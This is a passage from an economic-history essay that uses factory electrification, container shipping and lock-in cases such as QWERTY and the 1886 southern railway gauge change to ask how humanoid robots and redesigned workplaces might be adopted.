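| 1919 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 53% |
| 1929 | 6.9 | 33.8 | 78% |

Electric motor capacity more than tripled between 1909 and 1919, but steam engine capacity fell by only about 4%. This is roughly what would happen if owners put motors into new or growing plants and kept their existing engines. Owners did not scrap steam engines on a large scale until the 1920s.

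The last column somewhat exaggerates the change because it measures the capacity of the motors, not the number of machines they drove. A plant might drive half its machines from a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other half from group motors totalling 100 horsepower, which makes its electric share 50%. If the owner then gives each machine in the electric half its own motor, and those motors total 500 horsepower, the share rises to 83%, although half the machines still run on steam.

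David and Wright think the delay happened mainly because the old plants still worked. Replacing a serviceable factory wasn't profitable, which is the situation the replacement rule describes. Where owners only added motors to old equipment, that equipment limited how they could use the motors.

Several things then changed at about the same time. From around 1914 to 1917, electricity from utilities became substantially cheaper in real terms as the companies built larger power stations and connected their networks. By 1919 more than half the motor capacity in factories ran on purchased power, whereas ten years earlier nearly two-thirds had run on power the factories generated themselves. Labour also became more expensive. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. After 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher,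 relative to prices in general, than a decade before, which made labour-saving layouts more valuable. Investment was also high in the 1920s, so many firms were building new plants anyway and could design them for unit drive from the start.

Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright measure it as total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something that most of manufacturing shared rather than separate inventions. Output per unit of capital, which had halved over the previous forty years, rose by about half in a decade.

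Electrification, higher wages and the spread of Ford's methods all fit this pattern well, and national totals can't separate their effects. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of motors and a changed labour market.

Other countries' experience suggests that motors alone were not enough to raise productivity. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from electric power. Across 108 British industries in the early 1930s, electricity use and labour productivity were at best moderately linked. British manufacturers paid about 50% more for electricity than American ones and used far less of it per worker, so they may have had less reason to reorganise. What happened in the United States in the 1920s may not apply well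 to other places.

### Evidence from counties and individual factories

More recent studies have used more detailed data than national totals. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses figures for individual industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early electricity was cheapest near hydroelectric stations, and it mattered most to industries that needed a lot of power. The study therefore measures the productivity gap between these industries and others, and compares that gap in counties within 70 km of a station with the gap in counties farther away.

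By 1900, being near a power station had raised output per worker by about 4% more in industries with high power needs than in those with low needs. The difference grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. It remained when Fiszbein and colleagues removed energy costs from the calculation, so cheaper power can't be the whole explanation. Near the stations, firms with high power needs also used more capital per worker and employed people in a wider range of occupations, which suggests that they were reorganising early. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle was the price and supply of electricity, not the difficulty of reorganising a factory.

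Their estimate for 1900 needs some caution because it relies on a 1912 map of hydroelectric stations. When they instead used a list of stations that existed in 1900, the results were much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920. They had no information about shafts or floor plans.

Their findings conflict less with the older account than they may seem to. When they compared industries across the country and ignored location, they too found no clear benefit before 1930. Firms with cheap electricity could gain quickly, but most firms didn't have it. The long national delay is therefore a poor guide to how fast any one factory could have changed.

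*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, using reports that North Carolina factories made to the state. One set of reports covers 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Each mill counts equally in that share, whatever the size of its motors.

Will Damron compared how each mill changed after electrification with how mills that had not electrified changed. This controls for lasting differences between mills, such as a good location. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. More productive mills were no quicker to electrify than others, which makes it less likely that good management explains the result. However, a mill could still have hired a better manager in the same year it bought its motors.

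These gains are well below Crocker's 20 to 30%. Extra machinery and power explain little of the increase, and Damron infers that most of it came from rearranging the factory. Mills that ran only on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, but mills that combined it with steam or water power were barely ahead. This supports the idea that a motor brings little benefit within an old system. But the evidence is indirect, because it compares different mills, and the reports didn't record whether an all-electric mill had kept its line shafts.

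Some benefits that engineers had predicted didn't appear. Electric mills could run some machines without the rest, but they were not significantly more likely to run a night shift. Their products were worth no more per unit of cotton.

Damron also examines why some owners waited, and finds support for more than one explanation:

- **Sunk investment.** Mills that ran on water power, which cost little once the wheel was in place, were slower to electrify than steam mills. New mills mostly chose electricity, especially after 1915. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did without it, and three of those had taken over an old factory.
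- **Finance.** In other industries in 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The gap shrinks to about 3 points between factories of the same industry and similar capital, so access to money probably mattered more than legal form.
- **Supply.** Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric station were more likely to have electricity. Five of the 19 new mills without it were in towns where no other mill had it either.

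Workers shared unevenly in the gains. Electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men and women in the cotton mills by roughly 3 to 5%, but not those of the lowest-paid. In other industries, wages as a share of the value of output were about 4 percentage points lower in factories with electricity than in those without. When Damron followed 1,140 of these factories over time, the fall in that share was under 2 points and could have been chance, so the evidence that electrification itself reduced it is weak.

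### Is a humanoid like a motor on the old shafts?

Policy Gradients applies this history to robots, arguing that humanoids are "more like swapping steam engines for electric motors than redesigning the factory floor". On this view, a firm that puts humanoids at existing workstations repeats what the Ponemah mill did in its basement, and firms that rearrange the work will gain more.

The comparison holds in several respects. In both cases, the buyer replaces one part of a working system and keeps the rest because it is already there, so the old layout limits what the new machine can do. A motor on a line shaft still had to turn every shaft in the building, and a humanoid at a packing bench still has to reach, lift and walk as the bench and aisles require. Equipment makers also have to adapt, as lathe makers did, since most tools still have handles and controls for people.

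Motors and humanoids replace very different costs, though. A motor on the old shafts replaced a source of power, and driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production cost, probably nearer a twentieth, so the direct savings were small and the layout mattered a lot. A humanoid replaces a worker, and in the earlier worked example, using humanoids at full human speed cut the old site's yearly cost by about a third, more than any motor could have saved by turning the same shafts. If humanoids become good enough, they could be very profitable in old layouts, even if a new layout would be better still.

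The human body also restricts a layout less than a shaft did. A shaft ran in a straight line, and every machine had to stand parallel to it and within reach of a belt. People can turn corners, carry parts and work almost anywhere with a floor and some light. Thanks partly to unit drive, many factories already place their machines in the order of production while people do the work. University of Colorado Boulder's *The Future of Robotic Assembly* (2024) notes that conveyors have set the pace of assembly lines since Ford's time, although most of the labour is still manual, as in BMW's engine assembly. Plants arranged in the order of production already have much of the benefit that shafts once prevented, so redesigning them for robots may add less than unit drive did.

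The constraints left for a redesign to remove are aisles, safe lifting weights, shelves within human reach and the human pace of work. These matter a great deal in a warehouse, where aisles can take up much of the floor, and less on a line where the product already moves from station to station. The motor analogy is therefore more persuasive for warehouses than for car assembly, so it doesn't work well as a general rule.

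The electric motor may also be more like the AI that controls a robot than like the robot's body. Manufacturers first used motors to drive the old shafts and later put them on each machine. Developers can similarly put AI in a humanoid, a fixed arm or a whole group of machines. A firm that starts with humanoids might carry some of its software and experience over to a new layout, but it could not divide up the humanoids and attach a piece to each machine.

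Group drive also has a modern counterpart in the factory that automates one department with specialised machines and leaves people or humanoids in the others. Owners used group drive for about three decades. It let them separate departments, make buildings safer and arrange machines more freely before most could justify a motor for each machine.

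## How the shipping container changed ports and cities

A shipping line that wanted to use containers needed lorry firms, railways, port authorities and dockworkers to change as well, because they all handled the same goods. A factory owner could rearrange the floor for unit drive without asking anyone outside the firm. The container is therefore a better guide than the electric motor to what happens when machines and the places they work in have different owners.

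### One crate, before and after

In 1954, a crate of machine parts going from a factory in Ohio to a customer in Germany would travel to Brooklyn by lorry or train, and dockworkers would carry it into a warehouse near the pier. When the ship was ready, they took it out again, lowered it into the hold and wedged it among other goods so that it wouldn't shift in heavy seas. At Bremerhaven another gang moved it beneath the hatch, hoisted it onto the dock, hauled it to a second warehouse and put it on a lorry or a railway wagon.

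The historian Levinson, in *The Box That Shrank the World*, describes a voyage on which the *Warrior* carried 194,582 separate bags, barrels, crates and cartons. The trade called this way of carrying cargo break-bulk shipping. The crossing took ten and a half days, but some of the cargo spent more than three months in transit. Loading and unloading accounted for more than a third of the voyage's cost.

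With a container, workers at the factory pack the crate into a large steel box with other goods and seal the doors. A lorry takes the box to the port and leaves it in an open yard. A crane lifts it into a rack in the ship, and another crane at the destination port sets it on a lorry or rail car. Nobody handles the crate until the customer opens the doors.

Railways and shipping lines had used steel containers since the 1920s, but the containers saved very little. In 1955 a steamship executive complained that "cargo containers have been more of a hindrance than a help." A docker had to climb a ladder onto each one, hook a cable to its four corners and climb down. In the hold, other dockers had to climb up to unhook it, then shove it into place among the barrels. Most containers made a single trip because nobody at the destination had freight to send back in them.

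Malcom McLean, who owned a large American lorry firm, made the container profitable by changing what surrounded it. In April 1956 his converted tanker, the *Ideal X*, carried 58 lorry bodies without their wheels from Newark to Houston, on a platform above the deck. TR News (2006) dates the modern container ship to the following year, when McLean had the cargo ship *Gateway City* rebuilt with racks below deck. It was 74 feet (23 metres) shorter than the *Ideal X* but held 226 containers.

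| Part of the system | Break-bulk cargo | Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Open hold, packed by hand | Racks below deck, more boxes stacked above |
| Lifting gear | Winches, slings and hooks | Cranes with a frame that locks onto the box |
| Lorry | Fixed body | Bare chassis that takes any box |
| Railway | Ordinary wagons | Flat cars, later with boxes two high |
| Port | Narrow piers with covered sheds | Long quays with large open yards |

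Each change depended on the others. A fast crane is of little use without a chassis waiting under it, and if too few customers have switched to containers, a ship full of container racks can't fill the empty space with loose barrels.

### Agreeing on one box

According to Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box*, McLean's engineer, Keith Tantlinger, designed containers with a socket at both ends of each corner post. A crane's lifting frame, called a spreader, has a cone-shaped lock at each corner. The crane lowers the cones into the sockets, turns them and lifts, so nobody has to climb onto the box. Similar locks fasten stacked boxes to each other.

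McLean's boxes were 35 feet (10.7 metres) long because that was the length of his lorry trailers. Other firms chose lengths that suited their own equipment, such as 17 or 28 feet, and most of the 58,000 privately owned containers in the United States in 1959 were under 8 feet. A box from the New York Central Railroad could not easily continue on the Missouri Pacific.

Standard fittings mattered more than the quality of any one design, as an invented example shows. If ten shipping lines all call at the same ten ports, and each line's boxes need their own type of crane, the lines need at least 100 cranes between them, most of which stand idle between visits. If every box has the same corner fittings, ten cranes may be enough until traffic grows. The lines can also lend each other boxes and fill them with whatever freight is going the other way, which was rarely possible with the containers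 of the 1920s.

After years of negotiation, the main shipping lines agreed on a box 40 feet long and 8 feet wide (12.2 by 2.4 metres), with a standard steel fitting at each corner. The United States adopted its standard in the early 1960s, and an international one followed later in the decade. *More history on the box that changed the world*, a forum post and so a weak source, credits Tantlinger with persuading McLean to give his patented designs to the industry. McLean's 35-foot length did not become the standard, but his company kept using it for years, and the fast ships it bought in 1972 still had room for 896 boxes of that size. A large firm could evidently keep a non-standard length for a while if it had enough traffic to fill its own ships.

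Investment followed the standard quickly. Levinson writes that within a few weeks in the summer of 1965, owners announced 26 projects to convert ordinary ships to container ships. He also writes that almost all North Atlantic trade was moving in container ships within three years of the first crossing in 1966, which seems too fast. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, reports that containers carried 14% of general cargo (packaged goods) at the Port of New York and New Jersey in 1967 and 31% in 1970. The port also served routes that adopted containers more slowly, so the North Atlantic share must have been higher, but a good deal of cargo was still loose.

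### What the handling figures cover

The most quoted figure about containers is a fall in loading cost from $5.83 a ton to 15.8 cents. Levinson traces it to McLean's accountants, who compared the cost of loading the *Ideal X* in 1956 with that of loading an average break-bulk ship. The lower figure therefore comes from the company that was promoting containers, and it describes one ship with 58 boxes. It covers only loading, not buying the boxes, packing them at the factory, converting the ship, sailing it or bringing back the empty boxes.

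People often exaggerate the figure even further. A photo caption in Levinson's own article describes McLean as "reducing shipping costs to less than 3%" of the old price. This can't be right if loading and unloading made up only a little over a third of the cost of a voyage like the *Warrior*'s, because most of the bill would have remained even if handling had been free.

There is more evidence that containers shortened ships' time in port. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1971 estimate by San Francisco's port commission that just unloading an ordinary cargo ship took seven to ten days, while a container ship could unload and load again within 48 hours. It also cites records from an unnamed port where the average stay fell from 8 days to 11 hours. The shipping company Matson, which began carrying containers to Hawaii in 1958, reported a fall from three weeks to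 18 hours, according to Marine Link. The figures differ because the ships and cargoes did, but all show a reduction of at least three-quarters.

Shorter port stays were probably worth more to shipowners than the saving on dock labour. Suppose a ship spends eight days in port for every four at sea, in line with the two-thirds of a ship's time that Ducruet and colleagues report for the break-bulk era. If the stay falls to 11 hours, the cycle shrinks from 12 days to about four and a half, and the same ship can make roughly 2.7 times as many voyages. Owners could then justify much larger ships, which had been a poor investment when they spent most of the year in port. The average new container ship was about five times as large in 1990 as in 1960. Ducruet and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling a ship's capacity from 2,500 to 5,000 twenty-foot boxes halves the cost of carrying each box.

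### How shipping left Manhattan and Brooklyn

Fast cranes and large ships need a lot of land, because hundreds of containers have to be ready in rows when a ship arrives. Seattle's port quadrupled in area between 1961 and 1973. Its land use per ton of cargo nearly doubled, so more trade explains only part of the growth.

Manhattan had almost no spare land. In the mid-1950s it was the largest port in the world, with narrow piers that stuck out into the water and crowded streets behind them. The port was already expensive. Levinson's *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006) cites a 1963 city estimate that handling a ton of general cargo cost $10 in New York and $5 in Baltimore. City officials planned to rebuild the old waterfront, and Levinson writes that they "fought doggedly but ultimately unsuccessfully" to keep the shipping lines.

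Shipping lines moved across the harbour to New Jersey. The Port Authority, which New York and New Jersey share, was already improving the docks at Newark when McLean was looking for a terminal. In 1949 it had considered the neighbouring waterfront in Elizabeth best suited to factories. By 1956 it wanted that land for ships, and Elizabeth's officials protested that it was breaking a promise not to take land without the city's consent. The Port Authority went on to build one of the first large ports laid out for containers there. Manhattan never installed container equipment and no longer has a freight port.

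Dockworkers lost the most. New York had more than 50,000 of them in the early 1950s, and many lived in neighbourhoods that had grown up around the piers. Their union tried to follow the work inland. In 1969 it won the "50-mile rule", which gave its members the right to pack and unpack containers holding several customers' goods within 50 miles (80 km) of the port. The rule applied to only about a fifth of the port's containers.

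Levinson calls the container a major contributor to the collapse of New York's industry between 1967 and 1975. Containers could plausibly have had this effect, because they left factories with little to gain from being near a pier. But motorways and cheaper land were already drawing factories out of old American cities, and in 1970 less than a third of the harbour's general cargo travelled in containers. It is hard to tell how many factories would have stayed if the piers had remained busy.

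### Did port cities gain?

New York is only one city, and an unusual one. The general effect of containers is hard to measure because ports grow when their cities do, so a busy port next to a growing city is weak evidence that the port caused the growth. Two groups of economists got around this problem by using the natural depth of harbours. Container ships sit deeper in the water than older ships, so naturally deep harbours were cheaper to convert. Depth beyond about 30 feet (9 metres) had been of little use before, so which cities had this advantage when containers arrived was largely a matter of luck.

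Ducruet and colleagues studied 553 port cities worldwide between 1950 and 1990. For each, they counted the patches of sea deeper than 30 feet in a ring 3 to 5 km from the port. They chose a ring because ports that dredge usually dig a narrow channel, which hardly changes the count. Cities with deep water gained more shipping than others from 1970 onwards, but not in the 1950s, before containers spread. The gain was smaller where sea, wetland or steep slopes left little room to build.

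The estimated effect of the extra ships on a city's population is close to zero, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a doubling of ship movements runs from about 9% fewer people to 11% more. Ducruet and colleagues explain the result by two effects that roughly cancel out. Better access to markets makes a port city more attractive, but the port takes land from other uses and brings noise, lorries and dirty air. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam cover more than 30% of their metropolitan areas. Levinson (2006), in *Thinking Out of the Box*, reports that Antwerp spent $4 billion on expansion in ten years and expropriated 4,500 acres (about 1,800 hectares) to keep up with its competitors.

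To estimate the effect on the whole world, the researchers modelled trade among 2,636 cities with and without containers. Containers raised world welfare, roughly what people can buy adjusted for how pleasant their city is, by 3.4%. The extra land that ports used cost about 0.28% of world GDP and reduced the gain by 8%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, such as a fixed supply of land in each city. In another simulation, new ports elsewhere took about half of Singapore's shipping, but Singapore's GDP still rose by 1% because it put the land and workers to better use. The loss of Manhattan's port may have similarly benefited the owners of its waterfront, though hardly its dockworkers.

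*The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) compared about 3,000 US counties between 1950 and 2010, using their proximity to harbours that were already very deep in 1953 to estimate the effect of container ports. Being within 100 km of a container port increased a county's population by about 70% relative to counties more than 300 km away. The effect faded with distance and was strongest in counties that had started with few people and little manufacturing, where land was probably cheap.

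Both results can be true because the studies cover different places. Ducruet and colleagues look at the city that contains the port, with its cranes and queues of lorries. A county 60 km away has nearly the same access to cheap shipping without either. Ducruet and colleagues also compare port cities with each other, while the other study compares coastal regions with places far from any container port, and some of the 70% must be people who moved between the two. The United States may also be unusual. When Ducruet and colleagues dropped North America from their data, their population estimate turned slightly negative, though not by enough to rule out chance.

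The comparison with container ports suggests that a large automated warehouse could benefit a region while doing little for the town beside it. The town would do even worse if the warehouse employed few people. Ports in the 1960s were only beginning to run with few workers.

### What the dockworkers negotiated

The two American dock unions responded to machinery differently. On the Pacific coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in 1960. According to *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012), the union accepted any new machine or method, even if it eliminated jobs. In return, employers paid for generous early retirement and raised pay and benefits for those who stayed. The agreement did not mention containers, which people still saw as a specialised technology for domestic routes.

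The International Longshoremen's Association, on the Atlantic coast, resisted longer. From 1966 its New York members had a guaranteed annual income, under which employers paid each enrolled worker for at least 1,400 hours a year whether or not there was work. In 2005, a charge on containers was still funding payments to New York dockworkers.

Bridgman measured how these deals affected costs. Between 1966 and 1970, the tonnage that New York's dockworkers handled per hour rose by 38%. If that gain had gone entirely into lower costs, labour cost per ton would have fallen to 1/1.38 of its old level, a drop of about 27%. After adjusting for changes in goods prices, wages per ton fell by 22%, but total labour cost per ton fell by only 11% because benefits rose. By 1975, the predicted fall was 58% and the actual fall was 14%. Costs fell substantially only in the late 1970s and 1980s, as the workers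 covered by the guarantees retired.

The Pacific figures are less clear. Bridgman says total labour cost there rose at first, but his summary shows it falling by 37% between 1966 and 1970, about as much as would be expected from the rise in productivity. The delay is therefore better established for New York, which was by far the larger port at the time.

Freight charges did not fall at first either. Between 1967 and 1972, when containers were spreading fastest, the cost of bringing goods into the United States stayed flat as a share of their value. Labour was only part of the reason, because shipping lines were also buying new ships and ports were buying cranes. Bridgman thinks trade in goods that fit into containers grew in those years mainly because governments had cut tariffs on them. This weakens Levinson's account of Japan, whose exports to the United States rose by 21% in 1969, the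 first full year of container service across the Pacific.

Customers had good reasons to switch to containers even while prices stayed the same. Brooks and colleagues cite an estimate that each day in transit costs between 0.6% and 2.1% of a shipment's value. Saving a week would then be worth roughly 4 to 15%, against a total freight cost of about 7% in 1973. Sealed boxes also greatly reduced theft.

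### How far terminals are automated

The container also made it possible to automate the yard, because a machine that can handle one container can handle nearly all of them. In the most modern terminals that Levinson describes, computer-controlled cranes take containers from lorries and stack them, and driverless vehicles carry them to the quay. Terminal operators usually call a site semi-automated if only the stacking is automatic, and fully automated if the vehicles are too. People often still control the cranes that load the ship, sometimes from an office.

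Rotterdam opened the first automated terminal in 1993, but most ports have not followed, even though terminals have flat ground, standard loads and few passers-by. One possible reason is that ships arrive late and boxes arrive in the wrong order, and experienced drivers are good at working around both. Cost is probably another reason. The replacement rule applies to terminals as well as factories, so automation is most likely to pay at busy ports where wages are high.

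American dockworkers' contracts now treat automation differently on each coast. On the Pacific coast, employers have had the right to automate since their 2008 contract, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have used it. The current agreement there runs until 2028. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their six-year contract from 2025 bars fully automated terminals but allows some semi-automated equipment if employers guarantee jobs alongside it. Arguments also continued on the Pacific coast after the 1960 agreement. In 2012 thousands of dockworkers refused to cross the picket lines of a few hundred office clerks who handled cargo records, work that computers could increasingly do.

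### What would be the container for robots?

The container succeeded because it had a fitting that any crane could grip, whatever the box held. Standard bins and pallets already play a similar role in warehouses, and a common signal for lifts and doors could do the same in shared buildings. A further step would be to put a standard handle or socket on objects, so that a simple gripper from any maker could pick up a toolbox, a machine part or a bag of laundry.

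Supporters of humanoids could reply that the human hand is already such a standard. People have made handles, switches and tools to fit it for centuries, and nobody needs to negotiate anything. But it is a very loose standard. A container crane always grips the same fittings at the same four corners, whereas a door handle in a compliant American building can be at any height within a 14-inch (355 mm) range and can be a lever, a bar or a loop. A robot that relies on the human standard has to be clever enough to cope with this variety, while the container let cranes stay simple.

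Containers also standardised work less than it seems. Someone still has to pack a cargo of 194,582 assorted items into boxes and unpack it. That job moved from the pier to factories and inland warehouses, which is why the New York union wanted the 50-mile rule. Similarly, moving sealed bins is easy to automate with robots, but filling them with mixed goods is much harder.

Containers did not suit all cargo. Oil, grain and ore travel in specialised ships that are loaded by pumping or pouring, and Bridgman found that in the late 1960s the freight cost of several such goods fell by more than that of clothing and household items, which fit easily into containers. Physical work may similarly need several standards for different kinds of load, and some tasks may fit none of them. A standard box is no help in repairing a burst pipe or getting someone out of bed, because the robot has to handle the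 pipe or the person directly. Manufacturers could sometimes make such tasks more uniform by redesigning the product, for example by putting the same bolts in the same places on every electric car's battery. But they would first have to agree on the bolts, and old cars would stay on the road for many years.

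## How a layout becomes hard to change

An old layout can survive because its buildings last a long time, because its equipment works only with matching equipment, because people and suppliers have built their skills and businesses around it, or because rules require it. Several of these causes often occur together, but they have different remedies, and only some explain why a whole industry might keep a layout that all its members would like to abandon.

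### Four causes of persistence

Buildings persist mainly because replacing them is expensive. *Zoning and the Dynamics of Urban Redevelopment* (Rollet, 2025) tracked about 833,000 parcels of land in New York City from 2004 to 2022. Developers put a new building on only about 22,000 of them, or 2.6%. At that rate, redeveloping every parcel would take roughly 700 years. The new buildings were on average 3.4 times as large as the ones they replaced, because developers need a lot of extra floorspace to recover the cost of permits, evictions and demolition.

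Railways show how equipment can depend on other equipment. In the early 1880s, most track in the American South had rails 5 feet (1,524 mm) apart, while nearly all track elsewhere in the country used 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm). *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how workers usually got a railway car across the boundary, by lifting it with a steam hoist and swapping the wheeled frame underneath for one of the other width. A car on a mismatched frame had to travel slowly, damaged the track and could tip over on a curve. Even so, a company deep inside the South would have lost by converting alone, because its trains could no longer have run on its neighbours' lines.

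Skills can also make a layout hard to change. A typist who has learned to touch-type on one keyboard layout is much slower on another. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how employers bought typewriters that the available typists could use, while typists learned the layout they expected to find at work. Typing schools had the same reason to teach the common layout.

New York's 1961 zoning code, which limits the size and use of buildings, is another example of a rule outlasting its purpose. Rollet argues that the code may have helped at first, because demand for floorspace had levelled off and the limits reduced the harm that industry did to its neighbours. Most of that harm has since faded, and floorspace often sells for two or three times what it costs to build more, but the limits remain. Relaxing them also takes a long time to have an effect. Ten years after the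 city allowed larger buildings on some parcels, developers had built only 9% of the extra floorspace.

The replacement rule covers an owner whose only problem is a long-lived building, but it doesn't cover railways and typists, because their best choice depends on what others have chosen.

### How early orders can settle the outcome

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled this kind of choice. Buyers arrive one at a time, each with worn-out equipment to replace, and choose between two new technologies, A and B. For each buyer,

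payoff from A = a + r·n_A, and payoff from B = b + r·n_B

- a and b are what the technologies would be worth to this buyer if nobody else had bought either.
- n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers of each.
- r is how much each earlier buyer adds to the payoff, for example because makers improve a product as they learn from its use.

Arthur assumed that buyers arrive in random order and that equal numbers naturally prefer technology A and technology B. A buyer chooses the less preferred technology only when it is far enough ahead.

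Suppose the technologies are humanoids and specialised systems, with invented figures for their value to each firm. Firms with varied work get 10 points from humanoids and 7.5 from specialised systems, firms with uniform work get the reverse, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 1 point to its value. A firm with uniform work will choose humanoids once they are three sales ahead, because the 3 extra points outweigh its 2.5-point preference for specialised systems. From then on, both types of firm buy humanoids and the lead grows. Specialised systems win in the same way if they get three sales ahead first.

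| First orders | Humanoids' lead | Chance that humanoids take the market |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 50% |
| One varied-work firm | 1 | 67% |
| Two varied-work firms | 2 | 83% |
| Three varied-work firms | 3 | 100% |
| Two uniform-work firms | −2 | 17% |

Humanoids' chance of taking the whole market is (S + d) / (S + H), where d is their current lead, S is the lead specialised systems need to win over varied-work firms, and H is the lead humanoids need to win over uniform-work firms. S and H are both 3, so if neither side starts with a lead, humanoids have an even chance. The first three orders then settle the market one time in four, and on average it takes nine orders. If uniform-work firms preferred specialised systems by 5.5 points instead of 2.5, H would be 6 and humanoids would start with a one-in-three chance.

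A subsidy for specialised systems would also have to be larger if it came after humanoids had extended their lead. When humanoids are three sales ahead, a subsidy of 1 point would bring the next uniform-work firm back to specialised systems. After 20 more humanoid sales, the next such firm would need more than 20 points. With constant payoffs (r = 0), each type of firm would keep buying what it naturally preferred, and the market would end up split about evenly.

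The model probably exaggerates how easily one type of robot could lock in. Humanoids and industrial arms share some parts, so a sale of one can help the other. If each sale in the example also added half a point to the rival's payoff, either type would need a lead of six orders to lock in, which would take 36 orders on average. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if further adoption stops bringing gains.

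His example of a shared market comes from cotton spinning. Ring frames worked well with only a narrow range of cotton grades, while spinning mules were less efficient but could handle a wider range. Mills had access to different cotton, so both machines remained in use until the 1920s. Specialised robots and humanoids differ in much the same way, so a lasting split of the market is at least as plausible as a single winner.

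### Was the keyboard a mistake?

David used the typewriter to argue that an industry can lock in the wrong technology. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his early typewriter so that the metal arms carrying the letters would not jam. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but by the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 of these typewriters in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters without those arms. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

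Touch typing developed on Remington's layout, now called QWERTY, and spread from the late 1880s. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so between about 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY as well. David describes this as adapting machines "to the habits of men" rather than the other way round, and humanoids are sold on much the same basis.

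The economist Paul David considered QWERTY "the wrong system" because August Dvorak had patented a supposedly faster layout in 1932. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. David argued that firms didn't follow the Navy because typists could take the training to another employer. But if the ten-day figure were right, even a typist who left after a year would have repaid the cost many times over, so either employers missed an easy profit or the figure is wrong.

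In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis call the keyboard story "highly problematic", and they had already challenged it in a 1990 paper. More broadly, they object that writers on path dependence, the lasting influence of early choices, treat three different situations as one. The warehouse examples below are invented.

| Degree | Meaning | Warehouse example |
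|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but causes no avoidable loss | An owner keeps an old warehouse because a new one would save less than it costs |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | An owner builds racking for a bin size that customers later abandon |
| Third | People know of a better, achievable option and don't take it | Ten firms keep incompatible bins although all know that a common bin would repay the cost of changing |

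Only the third degree is a market failure. A firm that keeps an old site because the replacement rule favours it is a first-degree case. On this view, many of the owners who kept their line shafts were not making a mistake, and a layout's age alone is weak evidence that anyone is losing by it.

Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare because someone can usually profit by preventing them. They discuss a later example of Arthur's in which the first buyer gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff grows faster. If every buyer's payoff depends on the final number of buyers, B is better once there are more than 30. Buyers who choose on current payoffs all pick A, but if they know the figures and expect a large market, they can all pick B and do better. However, if informed buyers choose at the same time, everyone picking A is also stable, because a lone buyer of B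 would get only 4. They therefore also need some reason to expect others to pick B.

An owner can provide that reason. If A and B are two places where firms might settle, a landowner at B can offer the first tenants cheap leases and recover the money from later ones. A robot maker or warehouse builder could similarly sell its first systems at a loss. This is less likely to work for something nobody owns, such as a common signal for lifts.

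A large early lead can also disappear. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format then arrived with a larger cassette and a four-hour recording time, and outsold Betamax within months. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory experiments and found none, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the history blog Jane Takes On History. Both examples suggest that markets often move away from a poor early choice, but it is much easier to replace a video recorder, or change a choice in a laboratory, than to replace a building.

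### The railways that changed gauge in two days

The southern railways are a stronger example of avoidable loss than the keyboard. By the 1880s, companies knew what the break in gauge was costing them, and fixing it was fairly cheap. Gross estimates the total cost at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in 2019 money. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific spent about 1.6 times as much on converting as its breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it could recover the money in under two years. But no company gained much by going first, because a line on the edge of the South that converted alone would only have moved the break to its other end.

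Most large railways in the region belonged to a cartel that fixed freight prices. In July 1885 its members decided to convert their track the following year, and in February 1886 they committed to a date. Companies spent the last weeks preparing the track and altering some of their locomotives and cars. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over the next day and a half, workers moved one rail inwards by 3 inches (76 mm) along 13,000 miles (21,000 km) of line. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains to run straight through. The share of southern track compatible with the standard gauge rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

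Gross compared freight on 52 routes from northern ports to inland southern cities before and after the change. On the shortest routes, of about 500 miles (800 km), rail freight rose by about 50% and steamship freight fell by about 30%. The change had no clear effect on total shipments by 1890, and the cartel did not lower its prices, so customers received little of the saving.

He argues that the cartel made the change easier by giving companies a place to coordinate and prices high enough to recover the cost. He thinks the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale without it. But this cartel covered only the South, and regions with other unusual gauges had converted by the early 1880s, so companies there evidently found other ways to agree.

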